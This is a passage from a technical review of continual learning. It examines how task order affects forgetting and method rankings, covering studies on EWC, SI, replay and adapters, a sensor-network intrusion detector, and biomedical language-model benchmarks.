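Allowing the greedy rule to return to earlier tasks removes the failure, and the loss then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$. This requires access to the old tasks' data, which continual learning usually rules out. A hybrid starts greedily and switches to a random order once the weight changes become small. It has the same guarantee as a random order, and in experiments it performed between the greedy and random orders.

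Li and Hiratani's simulations show a milder form of the problem. For tasks related like the branches of a tree, the order with the best final result performed worse than the average order until about the fourth task, so choosing the best next task at each step would have missed it.

### The case for grouping similar tasks

*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, October 2026) seems to support the opposite advice. It derives upper limits on forgetting in online learning, where the model sees each example only once. Some of these limits are lowest when similar tasks come close together.

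One measure of forgetting uses the weights rather than accuracy. For each old task, it takes the squared distance between the final weights and the best weights for that task, then subtracts the same distance measured just after learning the task. Two tasks are similar if their best weights are close. Each pair of tasks adds to total forgetting the squared distance between their best weights, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two tasks' positions in the order. Putting the most similar pairs in the positions with the largest coefficients helps keep the total low.

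For tasks in positions $i$ and $j$ out of $T$, the coefficient depends on the expression

$$x^{T-i}-x^{j-i}+x^{T-j}$$

Lin and colleagues' exact formula for linear models contains the same expression, with $x = 1 - n/p$, where $n$ is the number of examples per task and $p$ is the number of weights, so $x$ is always below one. With $x = .5$ and six tasks, the expression is −.41 for the tasks in positions 1 and 2, and 1 for those in positions 1 and 6. The negative value means that a larger difference between neighbouring tasks *reduces* forgetting, so neighbours should be dissimilar and similar tasks far apart.

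In Cao and colleagues' theory, the best place for similar tasks depends on whether $x$ is above or below one. With $x=2$, the coefficient is 46 for positions 1 and 2 and 1 for positions 1 and 6, so similar tasks should be neighbours. When the loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, $x=4(1-\gamma\mu)^n$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of examples per task. If $\gamma\mu$ is .001, $x$ falls below one after about 1,390 examples per task. Below one, the coefficients simplify to $x^{T-j}$ (up to a common factor), and similar tasks should be far apart, as Lin and colleagues also concluded.

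The factor of 4 comes from inequalities in the proof. The training itself multiplies the distance to the current task's best weights by $(1-\gamma\mu)^n$, which is always below one. If the loss can be flat in some directions, the proof works for any $x$ larger than one. So part of the disagreement comes from how loose the upper bounds are, and an order that minimises an upper bound may not minimise forgetting.

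The two theories also define similarity differently. In the three-line example, all the tasks share a solution. If that solution counts as the best weights for each task, every gap is zero, and Cao and colleagues' theory ranks 0–30–60 and 0–60–30 equally. Their theory covers tasks whose best weights differ, while the projection picture covers tasks that could all be solved at once.

The experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained a small network on six tasks, with one pass over 2,000 images per task. Two of the tasks were the same problem with different training images, and the researchers moved the second of these later and later in the sequence.

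| Position of the repeated task | Final average accuracy, shuffled-pixel MNIST | Final average accuracy, split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 23.2% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 21.7% |

Keeping the two together gains about two points in both cases, probably largely because of the single pass. After seeing 2,000 images once, the network hasn't finished learning the task, so an immediate repeat works like extra training. In the projection picture, where the model trains on each task to convergence, an immediate repeat would change almost nothing. Bell and Lawrence trained for 1,000 to 3,000 passes over each task and rearranged every task, while Cao and colleagues moved only one. Grouping is a reasonable choice for short online training on related data, but the evidence favours mixing when training on each task is long.

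Experiments like these also can't isolate the effect of order. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that moving a task changes both how similar it is to its neighbours and the network's history when it reaches the task. In their test, a network learned to copy another network whose weights slowly drifted. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed which parts of the drift it retained best, and cutting the same drift into shorter tasks also changed what it retained. Two studies that use the same method and tasks but different orders are therefore testing different learners.

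### How the ranking of methods changes

None of the theories above covers elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or replay, which change the path the weights take. The best evidence on how these methods respond to task order is De Lange and colleagues' large comparison on Tiny ImageNet. Besides the random order reported earlier, they ran the ten tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy. The table shows final average accuracy on the base network.

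| Method | Random order | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 21.3% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence (SI) | 33.9% | 33.4% | 40.8% |
| EWC | 42.4% | 34.1% | 41.8% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 41.9% | 43.5% | 41.6% |
| Plain replay | 37.3% | 38.3% | 33.5% |
| iCaRL | 47.3% | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 50.6% | 43.2% |

Changing the task order can reverse the ranking of methods. EWC beat plain replay by five points in the random order and by eight from hard to easy, but lost to it by four from easy to hard. SI was behind replay in two orders and ahead in the third. LwF varied by only two points and beat replay in all three orders, so its lead over replay is a safer conclusion than EWC's.

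EWC's average forgetting was 7.5 points in the random order, 13.3 from easy to hard and 1.5 from hard to easy. Adding this lost accuracy back to the final accuracy gives a learning accuracy of about 49%, 46% and 43% respectively. Starting with the hard tasks made EWC more rigid, since it learned each task less well but kept almost all of what it learned. The same calculation gives nearly the same pattern for SI.

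This may be because the study's tuning procedure weakens the penalty only when the network can't learn a new task well enough. Hard tasks at the end may force the procedure to weaken the penalty when there are many old tasks to forget, while easy tasks at the end can probably be learned under a strong penalty. If so, part of the order effect comes from the tuning rule, and setting the penalty's strength another way could make EWC less sensitive to order.

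The individual scores are uncertain. They again have no error bars, and gradient episodic memory's score varied across the three orders (45.1%, 30.7% and 35.1%) for no obvious reason. The results also depend on the network. On the small network, EWC beat plain replay in all three orders, by between two and six points.

### All 24 orders of four tasks

Running three task orders once each isn't enough to separate the effect of order from chance. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran every possible order of four tasks three times with each of four methods, 288 runs in total.

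The four tasks were to predict where a vehicle will end up at urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts, using its recent movement, the vehicles around it and a map. The urban merges had only 5,378 recorded trajectories, a tenth as many as the next smallest task, and differed most from the others in vehicle speed. The methods were sequential fine-tuning, dark experience replay, and two others that use stored examples to constrain updates, SyReM and gradient scenario memory. All three memory methods could store 2,000 records, about 0.7% of the data.

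Li and colleagues measured the distance in metres from the true end point to the nearest of several predicted ones, and the miss rate, the share of cases where that distance was too large. For both measures, they calculated a version of backward transfer and the average error on each task just after the model learned it. They then separated the variation between runs by source.

| Measure | Order of tasks | Part of the order effect due to the first task | Method | Method and order combined | Differences between repeated runs |
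|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error after learning | 71.3% | 69.6% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| Miss rate after learning | 64.6% | 58.3% | 1.7% | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| Backward transfer, distance | 76.3% | 75.7% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 91.3% | 89.8% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |

All the percentages are shares of the total variation. On these measures, task order mattered far more than the method, and almost all of the effect of order came from which task was first.

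The effect of task order came largely from one task, the urban merges. When a new network started with them, its average error on them was 21.5 metres and it missed 94% of the time. When it started with one of the other tasks, its error was between 1.0 and 2.8 metres. The urban-merge data were too few, too unusual or both for a network to learn from scratch. The error on urban merges was only 3.3 metres when they came second and 1.2 metres when they came last. When Li and colleagues left out the six orders that began with urban merges, the share of variation due to order dropped to between 19% and 40%, and differences between repeated runs became the largest source of variation in three of the four measures.

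This bad start also made backward transfer look excellent. Their version of the measure averages over every stage of training, and the first task counts at every stage. With four tasks, its initial error gets a weight of

$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}$$

In runs that began with the urban merges, the average error, weighted this way, was 13.7 metres initially and 1.5 metres later. Backward transfer was therefore an improvement of 12.2 metres, but nearly all of it was recovery from an initial failure to learn. The same fault in the metric made methods with poor learning accuracy look good at not forgetting.

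Rankings based on these measures were unstable. Each of the four methods had the lowest distance error after learning in at least three of the 24 orders. The ranking of the four methods was completely reversed between two orders that differed only in their last two tasks. But both orders began with the urban merges, and the rankings followed from how badly each run happened to start, before the two sequences diverged. Depending on the measure, the best method beat the runner-up by more than the usual variation between runs in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders.

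Final error gave a much clearer ranking. SyReM averaged 1.08 metres over all 24 orders, against 1.43 for gradient scenario memory and 1.63 for both dark experience replay and sequential fine-tuning. In 17 orders, SyReM led by more than the variation between runs, which no other method did in any order. Whether a ranking holds when the task order changes therefore depends partly on the measure. Final error, the measure that matters most to users, gave the most stable ranking here.

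Even so, a comparison across studies could easily be misleading. SyReM's final error ranged from 0.87 to 1.99 metres depending on the task order, and fine-tuning's ranged from 1.18 to 2.14 metres. If one study had tested SyReM in its worst order and another fine-tuning in its best, fine-tuning would have appeared clearly better.

Runs that began with the urban merges, the most atypical task, had an average final error of 1.28 metres, compared with about 1.5 for every other starting task. That agrees with the advice to put atypical tasks first, although the initial error was very high and the task was the smallest. Li and colleagues tried to explain the order effect with a number that describes whether the differences between neighbouring tasks grow or shrink along the sequence. They had chosen it from 300 candidates by comparing them with the same results. It correlated well with the four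 measures, but the position of the urban merges correlated better. Little of the relationship remained once they accounted for that position, except for backward transfer in the miss rate. Researchers who tested only a few orders could have mistaken the effect of placing one small task for a general law about similarity.

Trying every order is impossible with ten tasks, so Li and colleagues recommend sampling orders so that each task comes first equally often, for which ten orders would be enough. They also recommend stating which orders a benchmark score averages over, and reporting both the final error and the average error on tasks after the first. They did not test EWC or SI, the two penalties whose scores changed most across De Lange and colleagues' three orders.

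## Five methods compared on 48 network-attack domains in four orders

In a 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI), learning without forgetting (LwF), experience replay and generative replay on a sequence of 48 tasks, which they ran in four different orders. They measured forgetting, new learning and training time. They recommend experience replay where old data can be stored and SI where storage is limited. Their results support the advice on replay much better than the advice on SI.

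### Attacks on a sensor network

The study simulates networks of small sensors that pass messages to one another until they reach a collecting node, the sink. A routing protocol called RPL gives each sensor a rank, which its neighbours use to choose a route. A compromised sensor can abuse this in four ways:

| Attack | What the compromised sensor does |
|---|---|
| Blackhole | Advertises a falsely low rank to attract traffic, then drops it |
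| DIS-flooding | Keeps broadcasting requests for routing information, so its neighbours swamp the network with replies |
| Worst parent | Manipulates ranks so that its neighbours choose poor routes |
| Local repair | Keeps triggering route repairs that aren't needed |

Each attack comes in three variants: one starts suddenly and continues, one switches on and off, and one gradually changes in strength. The networks have 5, 10, 15 or 20 sensors. Four attacks, three variants and four sizes make 48 domains, with 20 simulated runs of each.

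Every minute, each sensor reports seven numbers, such as its rank and how many routing messages it has sent. The sink computes the mean and standard deviation of each across the network, giving 14 numbers a minute. A small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, then labels the traffic as normal or under attack. The two labels never change, so this is a domain-incremental problem.

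### The four orders

Banerjee and colleagues gave each domain a generalisation score, based on how well a model trained on it performs on other domains. The best-to-worst order runs from the highest score to the lowest, and the worst-to-best order reverses it. The alternating order switches between high-scoring and low-scoring domains, and the random order ignores the scores.

The scores require data from many domains in advance, so a deployed detector could not order its own training this way. The orders test robustness. They differ from the easy-to-hard orders of De Lange and colleagues because a domain can be easy to learn but teach a model little about the others.

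### The three measures

Let $R_{t,i}$ be the performance on domain $i$ after training on domains 1 to $t$, with $T=48$. Stability is backward transfer, computed after every domain from the second onwards and then averaged:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left(R_{t,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Early domains enter this average many more times than late ones. The first domain carries about 9% of the total weight and the first ten carry 53%, so the score depends heavily on how the sequence begins.

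Plasticity is the average of $R_{j,j}-R_{j-1,j}$, the gain on a domain from training on it, from the second domain onwards.

Training efficiency compares a method's training time on each domain, $TT_a(t)$, with the shortest time any method took on that domain, $TT_{\min}(t)$. The score is the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$TE(a) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{TT_{\min}(t)}{TT_a(t)}\right)^{1/T}$$

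If the fastest method needs 10 minutes on each of two domains and another needs 20 and 40, the slower method's ratios are 0.5 and 0.25. Its score is their geometric mean, 0.35, so it typically takes 2.8 times as long. Dividing one method's score by another's gives their typical relative speed, regardless of which method was fastest.

### Detection after all 48 domains

Each cell below gives the F1 score and then the AUC, both averaged over the four orders. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random sample of normal traffic, so random guessing gives 0.5.

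| Attack | No protection | Experience replay | EWC | SI | LwF | Generative replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
| DIS-flooding | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| Local repair | 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.77 |
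| Worst parent | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.58 |

Experience replay has the highest F1 on each of the four attacks. Its average is 0.78, compared with 0.61 for EWC, 0.59 for SI and 0.54 for the unprotected network. Generative replay did not beat the unprotected network's F1 on any attack, and LwF beat it only on blackhole, although Banerjee and colleagues credit both methods with small improvements.

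On DIS-flooding, EWC and SI both have an AUC of 1.00 but F1 scores of only 0.82 and 0.88. With an AUC that high, some cut-off would separate attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly, so the networks can still distinguish the attack and the low F1 scores come from using the wrong cut-off. Resetting the cut-off on a few labelled examples might recover most of the loss.

The study has no joint-training baseline, which makes replay's weaker results hard to judge. An AUC of 0.69 on blackhole attacks could mean that the network forgot a good deal despite replay, or that the 14 features contain too little information for any method to do better. Kaveh, Rohner and Johnsson (2024) found that pooling data was effective across the blackhole variants and network layouts they simulated in *Impact Of Attack Variations And Topology On Iot Intrusion Detection Model Generalizability*. A network trained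 on all 48 domains together might therefore do considerably better than 0.69, but confirming this would require training one.

### What changed with the order

These are the stability scores, where zero means no forgetting:

| Method | Random | Best to worst | Worst to best | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.32 | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Experience replay | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
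| EWC | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| SI | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| LwF | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Generative replay | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.35 | −0.32 |

And these are the plasticity scores:

| Method | Random | Best to worst | Worst to best | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Experience replay | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
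| LwF | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Generative replay | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

EWC's plasticity lay between 0.08 and 0.19 and was 0.16 in the worst-to-best order.

The order of the domains barely affected experience replay, which is probably the most useful result in the study for anyone who can't control what arrives next. Order did affect EWC. In the best-to-worst order, EWC forgot nearly as much as the unprotected network, and LwF forgot slightly less than EWC. EWC did much better than LwF in the random order and much worse in the worst-to-best order, so a study that used only one order could have ranked either method higher.

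Generative replay's plasticity in the worst-to-best order was 0.38, slightly below the unprotected network's 0.40. In all four orders, its plasticity was within 0.02 of that network's and its stability was only 0.02 to 0.04 better, so the generated traffic seems to have had almost no effect. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the generator failed to capture how real traffic develops over time and added noise instead. That fits the 2017 finding that replaying random noise gives a network no protection.

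The unprotected network's plasticity ranged from 0.13 to 0.40 across the four orders, although nothing restrained its learning. The most likely reason is that a network that starts with widely useful domains already does fairly well on the next one, so it has less to gain. Damage to its ability to learn could also lower the gain, and the study doesn't report the scores before and after training separately, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

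### Is synaptic intelligence rigid or just well prepared?

SI gained only 0.03 to 0.06 from training on a new domain, which could mean either that it hardly learned or that it already performed well. The published figures allow a rough check. Final average performance equals the average score just after training on each domain plus the average change since then, and the stability score approximates that change. Subtracting stability from the mean F1 therefore gives the approximate score just after training on a domain, and subtracting plasticity as well gives the approximate score just before.

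| Method | Final F1 | Just after training | Just before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Experience replay | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| EWC | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61–0.72 |
| SI | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| LwF | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Generative replay | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

This assumes that Banerjee and colleagues computed stability and plasticity from F1. They don't say which metric they used, but the same sum with AUC would give the unprotected network a value above 1, which is impossible unless it forgot much less at the end than on average.

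SI started each new domain at about the same level as the other methods, but after training it was far behind all of them except LwF, which scored about as low. SI's low plasticity therefore reflects rigidity, meaning that it learned less from training. The estimate of the score just after training should be most reliable for SI, because its backward transfer stayed near zero. Even if SI's forgetting at the end had been twice the average, that score would be about 0.74, still well short of replay's 0.89.

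Low forgetting is therefore weak evidence in SI's favour. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) warns that backward transfer becomes less informative when a network has lost much of its plasticity, so it also tracks accuracy throughout training. A network frozen after its first domain would score zero on both stability and plasticity, and would need no further training time. SI's results are close to that. Banerjee and colleagues did not test a frozen network, so it isn't clear how much SI's 47 later rounds of training improved on the first.

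The study's discussion describes SI's plasticity as extremely low and the method as less suitable where attacks change quickly. Changing attacks are the reason for retraining a detector, so this assessment is more accurate than the study's conclusion, which calls SI a well-rounded alternative that balances all three criteria.

A weaker penalty might have helped, but an earlier experiment suggests the benefit would be limited. In *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on 11 tasks and varied the strength of each method. EWC and SI could not reach high stability without losing plasticity, and SI lost more. Experience replay kept its plasticity even at very high stability.

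Anthes and colleagues' explanation is that much of the change inside a network is harmless to old tasks. Suppose an old task's output is $h_1-h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of two hidden units. If later training moves them from (2, 1) to (5, 4), the output is still 1. If it moves them to (3, 1), the output becomes 2 and performance on the old task drops. They found that strong weight penalties suppress both harmful and harmless change. However, each of their tasks had its own output layer. The attack detector uses one output layer for all 48 domains, so less of the change inside it may be harmless.

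### Training time

| Method | Random | Best to worst | Worst to best | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Experience replay | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EWC | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SI | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| LwF | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Generative replay | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The abstract describes SI as highly efficient to train, and the table supports this. The ratios of the scores in the table imply that SI took at most 23% longer than unprotected training, while replay took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long and EWC more than four times as long. The discussion says at one point that EWC and SI gain stability at the expense of both plasticity and efficiency, which is true of EWC but not of SI.

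In the worst-to-best order, SI was about 8% faster than unprotected training. The method itself can't explain this, because SI adds computation to plain training and all the methods made the same 100 passes over the data. Something else, such as the load on the machine, must have affected the timings. Differences of about 10% therefore mean little here, but the gaps between SI, replay and EWC are too large to explain this way.

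EWC's slowness probably comes from the implementation. Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to repeated estimation of the Fisher information. If their code computes the estimate one example at a time, each pass takes 256 times as many steps as a training pass, which uses batches of 256. On a network this small, a step on one example can take nearly as long as a step on 256, so the estimate could take longer than the training. Using only a few hundred examples would remove most of that time, and it worked almost as well as using the full data in van de Ven's 2025 tests. Other studies found little difference in speed between EWC and SI. In *Entropy-based Stability-Plasticity for Lifelong Learning* (2022), online EWC took about 164 minutes and SI about 167, and Hallak and Kem also found similar times for the two.

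Tight storage is also a doubtful reason to choose SI. If the recurrent layer has 14 inputs and 64 units, it has about 20,000 weights. SI keeps two numbers for each weight between tasks, which takes about 160 kilobytes. The same space would hold about 2,900 of the sink's one-minute summaries, or an hour of traffic for each of the 48 domains. The system also sends its logs to a server, where 160 kilobytes is unlikely to matter. A legal ban on keeping traffic data would be a better reason to choose SI.

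### One dataset and one training recipe

All 48 domains are simulations of the same routing protocol, described by the same 14 features. They consist of 12 versions each of four attacks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 48 unrelated tasks would. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations lack the physical noise of real networks and that they did not measure energy or memory use on real devices. They also do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so gaps of a few hundredths, such as generative replay's lead in stability over no protection, may be due to chance.

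The attack study trained every method with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256 and 100 passes over each domain. Using the same settings for every method doesn't ensure that they suit each one. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) changed only the training settings on 20 rotated-digit tasks, using dropout, small batches and a learning rate that fell after each task. Average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 61.4% for EWC and by 9 points for replay. Plain sequential training rose from 46.3% to 70.8%, which was higher than EWC's accuracy with either the old or new settings. Similar settings might shrink each method's advantage over plain sequential training in the attack study.

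The study did not compare different penalty strengths, which matters most for EWC and SI. A penalty that suits five tasks can restrict learning far too much by the fortieth, as EWC's decline within 20 tasks in *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* suggests. The study would be more informative if it tested several strengths for each penalty, with and without decay of old importances, and used several random orders instead of one. Its data and code are public, so this is feasible. Replay would probably still beat SI, since it leads by 0.19 in final F1 and by at least 0.25 in plasticity in every order, but EWC's place in the ranking could easily change.

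## The comparison on pretrained language models

The intrusion detector was a small network that started from random weights. A pretrained language model has hundreds of millions or billions of weights that already encode much about language, so it needs to learn less from each new task but can forget more. Rankings from small networks may not apply to pretrained models.

### Ten biomedical tasks in eight orders

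In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ten biomedical tasks one after another, in eight different orders. The tasks include answering questions about medical research, checking health claims, finding relations between drugs, genes and diseases, and labelling the topics of Covid-19 papers. Each task has at most 1,000 training examples, and the model answers with one of the task's labels, such as yes, no or maybe. The main tests used T5-base, an older Google model with 222 million trainable weights, and made ten passes over each task's data.

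Replay, gradient episodic memory (GEM) and A-GEM, a less computationally demanding version of GEM, could store only five examples per task, so they had at most 45 old examples when the tenth task arrived. LAMOL used the language model itself to generate up to 100 examples of old tasks before each new task. The L2 penalty here pulls every weight equally towards its value at the end of the previous task, not towards zero as in Dohare and colleagues' tests. Adapters and O-LoRA train small added modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

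The paper does not report learning accuracy, shown in the last column, but it can be calculated from final average accuracy and backward transfer. With ten tasks, it equals the final average minus 0.9 times backward transfer. For fine-tuning, backward transfer is −46.1, so learning accuracy is 28.5 + 0.9 × 46.1 = 70.0.

| Method | Final accuracy, range over eight orders | Mean final accuracy | Mean backward transfer, in points | Learning accuracy (derived) |
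|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19–36% | 28.5% | −46.1 | 70.0% |
| O-LoRA | 35–48% | 42.1% | −34.4 | 73.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 41–56% | 48.1% | −26.3 | 71.8% |
| A-GEM | 45–59% | 51.8% | −24.3 | 73.6% |
| LAMOL | 48–55% | 52.1% | −21.8 | 71.7% |
| L2 penalty | 52–70% | 59.1% | −16.6 | 74.0% |
| Replay | 58–64% | 60.3% | −10.7 | 69.9% |
| GEM | 67–74% | 70.9% | −4.3 | 74.7% |
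| Adapters | 72–73% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Joint training | 75–77% | 76.1% | – | – |

Mean final accuracy differs by 42 points between fine-tuning and GEM, but the derived learning accuracies all lie within five points of each other. The methods therefore differ here almost entirely in how well they retain earlier tasks. On average, protecting earlier tasks reduced new learning little or not at all, and the L2 penalty and GEM scored four to five points higher than fine-tuning on new tasks. Perhaps staying close to the pretrained weights reduces overfitting when a task has only 1,000 examples.

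The sixth order is an exception to the averages. Replay had its mildest backward transfer there, −5.3, but also its lowest derived learning accuracy, 63.6%, against 71.9% for fine-tuning, so it forgot little partly because it had learned less.

GEM beat replay in every order, and the L2 penalty always beat EWC. Replay beat the L2 penalty in six orders and lost in two, which is too close to rank them. Replay led by 8 points in the fourth order and the L2 penalty led by 9 in the eighth, so a study that used only one order could have reported a clear win for either.

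Five stored examples are only 0.5% of a full training set, which makes this a hard test for replay. Replay still beat LAMOL by eight points on average, although LAMOL trained on more examples of old tasks. The real examples were evidently much more useful than the generated ones.

Forgetting was worst on the Covid-19 papers, which can have several topics each. This is partly because the scoring counts an answer that misses one topic out of three as entirely wrong. There was less forgetting on question answering and relation extraction.

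### What the protection cost

Zeng and colleagues measured computation in GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors. Replay-based methods took roughly four to nine times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning, and GEM took more than six times as many on T5-base. Adding a single memory batch as large as the new one should only double the computation. But if the code processes a separate memory batch for each old task, the average step over ten tasks handles 5.5 batches, which is within the measured range. Much of the extra computation would then be due to the implementation.

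On T5-base, joint training on all ten tasks took about twice as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning, and on the largest model it took about six times as many. If the tasks are of equal size, repeating joint training after every task would multiply these figures by 5.5, to about 11 and 33 times. Replay takes fewer GPU-hours than that, but on T5-base it takes more than one round of joint training at the end.

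### Why the plain L2 penalty beat EWC

In the two-weight example, EWC solved both tasks because it identified which weight to protect, while a uniform penalty solved neither. On T5-base, however, the uniform penalty scored 11 points higher than EWC.

A likely reason is the vanishing gradient that Liu and Chang describe. With the common shortcut for the Fisher information, a task that the model is 99% sure of after training gets about a hundred times less protection than one it is 90% sure of, so no single penalty strength suits both. The L2 penalty applies equally to both. A large pretrained model can also probably fit 1,000 short examples by changing many weights slightly, so a penalty on all movement restricts it less than it restricts a model with two weights.

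Tuning may matter as much. Zeng and colleagues kept the settings fixed within each model, and EWC's score was sensitive to them. In the first task order, cutting the passes over each task from ten to five lowered EWC's score from 51.2% to 30.5%, while fine-tuning stayed at about 23%. EWC's ranking in this table is therefore less certain than its loss in all eight task orders suggests.

### A change of model

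Zeng and colleagues repeated the first order with two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which have 0.6 and 4 billion weights, using five passes per task. Final average accuracy was:

| Method | T5-base | Qwen, 0.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| EWC | 30.5% | 45.0% |
| Adapters | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| GEM | 68.8% | 38.2% |

GEM fell from the best of these four to the worst, below even unprotected fine-tuning. On the model with 4 billion weights it recovered to 55.6%, still behind replay and the regularisation penalties. Those methods gained most from the larger model, while joint training rose only from 75.1% to 77.9%, so the extra weights seem mainly to have reduced interference between tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, where the networks were not pretrained on other data, EWC did worse on larger networks.

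Zeng and colleagues suggest that GEM's constraints restrict learning more in Qwen's architecture, but leave the mechanism to future work. The optimiser is another possible cause. GEM corrects the gradient, but Adam-family optimisers then rescale it separately for each weight, which can undo the correction. In the earlier A-GEM example, the old gradient was (−1, 1) and the corrected step was (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the old loss unchanged. If recent gradients had typical sizes of 0.1 and 1 for the two weights, Adam would turn the step into (5, 0.5). Its dot product with the old gradient would be −4.5, so the old loss would rise.

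Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, measured this effect with a different method, which limits how far weights can move in directions that earlier tasks used. When they applied the limit to the gradient but not to Adam's final update, accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 82.1% to 60.3%. If T5-base was trained with the same optimiser, this effect can't fully explain GEM's collapse on Qwen, because GEM worked well on T5-base. All the Qwen results come from one task order.

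### Separate parameters for each task

An adapter is a small pair of layers inserted into a network. In T5-base, it compresses each internal vector to 48 numbers, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the original vector. Each task trains its own adapters while the pretrained weights stay frozen. Because tasks share only the frozen weights, the model can learn a seventh task without changing its answers on the third.

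Task order can't matter for the adapters either, since each one starts from the same frozen network. The spread in their scores over the eight orders, from 72.0% to 73.3%, is therefore a rough measure of chance variation in this benchmark.

A model with a separate adapter for each task needs the right one for each input, so the task must be given or inferred. Zeng and colleagues do not describe how their system selects the adapter. The number of weights also grows with every task, although the adapters had only 37.4 million trainable weights, compared with 222 million in the full network. The drop from 68.4% to 59.7% on the smaller Qwen model shows that a small module can be too weak to adapt a frozen network well.

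Kim and Choi tested how well freezing works, using a baseline that adapts the network on the first task and then freezes its main layers. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline matched their fully trainable method at sorting user requests into 150 categories, scoring 93.1% against 92.5%. On 40 relations between people and organisations, it scored lower, at 66.9% against 77.4%. Many of those relations are nearly identical, such as a person's city of residence and city of death, and the frozen features separate them poorly.

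Separate modules also prevent tasks from sharing what they learn. *CRAM* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that handles images and text. Training it on one answer format, such as multiple choice, ruined its performance on others, even though its answers often had the right meaning. Visual skills carried over better between tasks. Its method separates groups of tasks with different instructions and shares modules within each group. This method averaged 74.7% over six tasks, against 37.9% for fine-tuning and 61.2% for replay. A method with shared parameters and a penalty reached 73.1%, outperforming existing methods with separate modules, which scored between 60% and 70%.

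Training only a few weights does not by itself protect against forgetting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. *TFGN* (2026) trained a model on six kinds of text in turn and found that ordinary LoRA's backward transfer was within 15% of full fine-tuning's. O-LoRA steers each task's update away from the directions of earlier updates, but it still lost 34 points in the biomedical tests.

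*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on RoBERTa, a smaller language model. Forgetting was 1.7% with LoRA and 24.2% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA's final accuracy was also lower, at 59.3% compared with 64.8%. If forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the first three of four tasks, accuracy just after training on each task averaged about 83% with full fine-tuning and only about 61% with LoRA. *From Weights to Features* (2026) raises a similar objection to EWC, that it can reduce forgetting simply by learning less.

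### Replay and distillation on larger models

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared replay with distillation, which penalises a model for departing from an earlier copy of itself. The comparison used three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, trained on eight tasks in one fixed order. The tasks included judging the stance of a text, summarising meetings, completing code and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and replay stored 1% of the old data.

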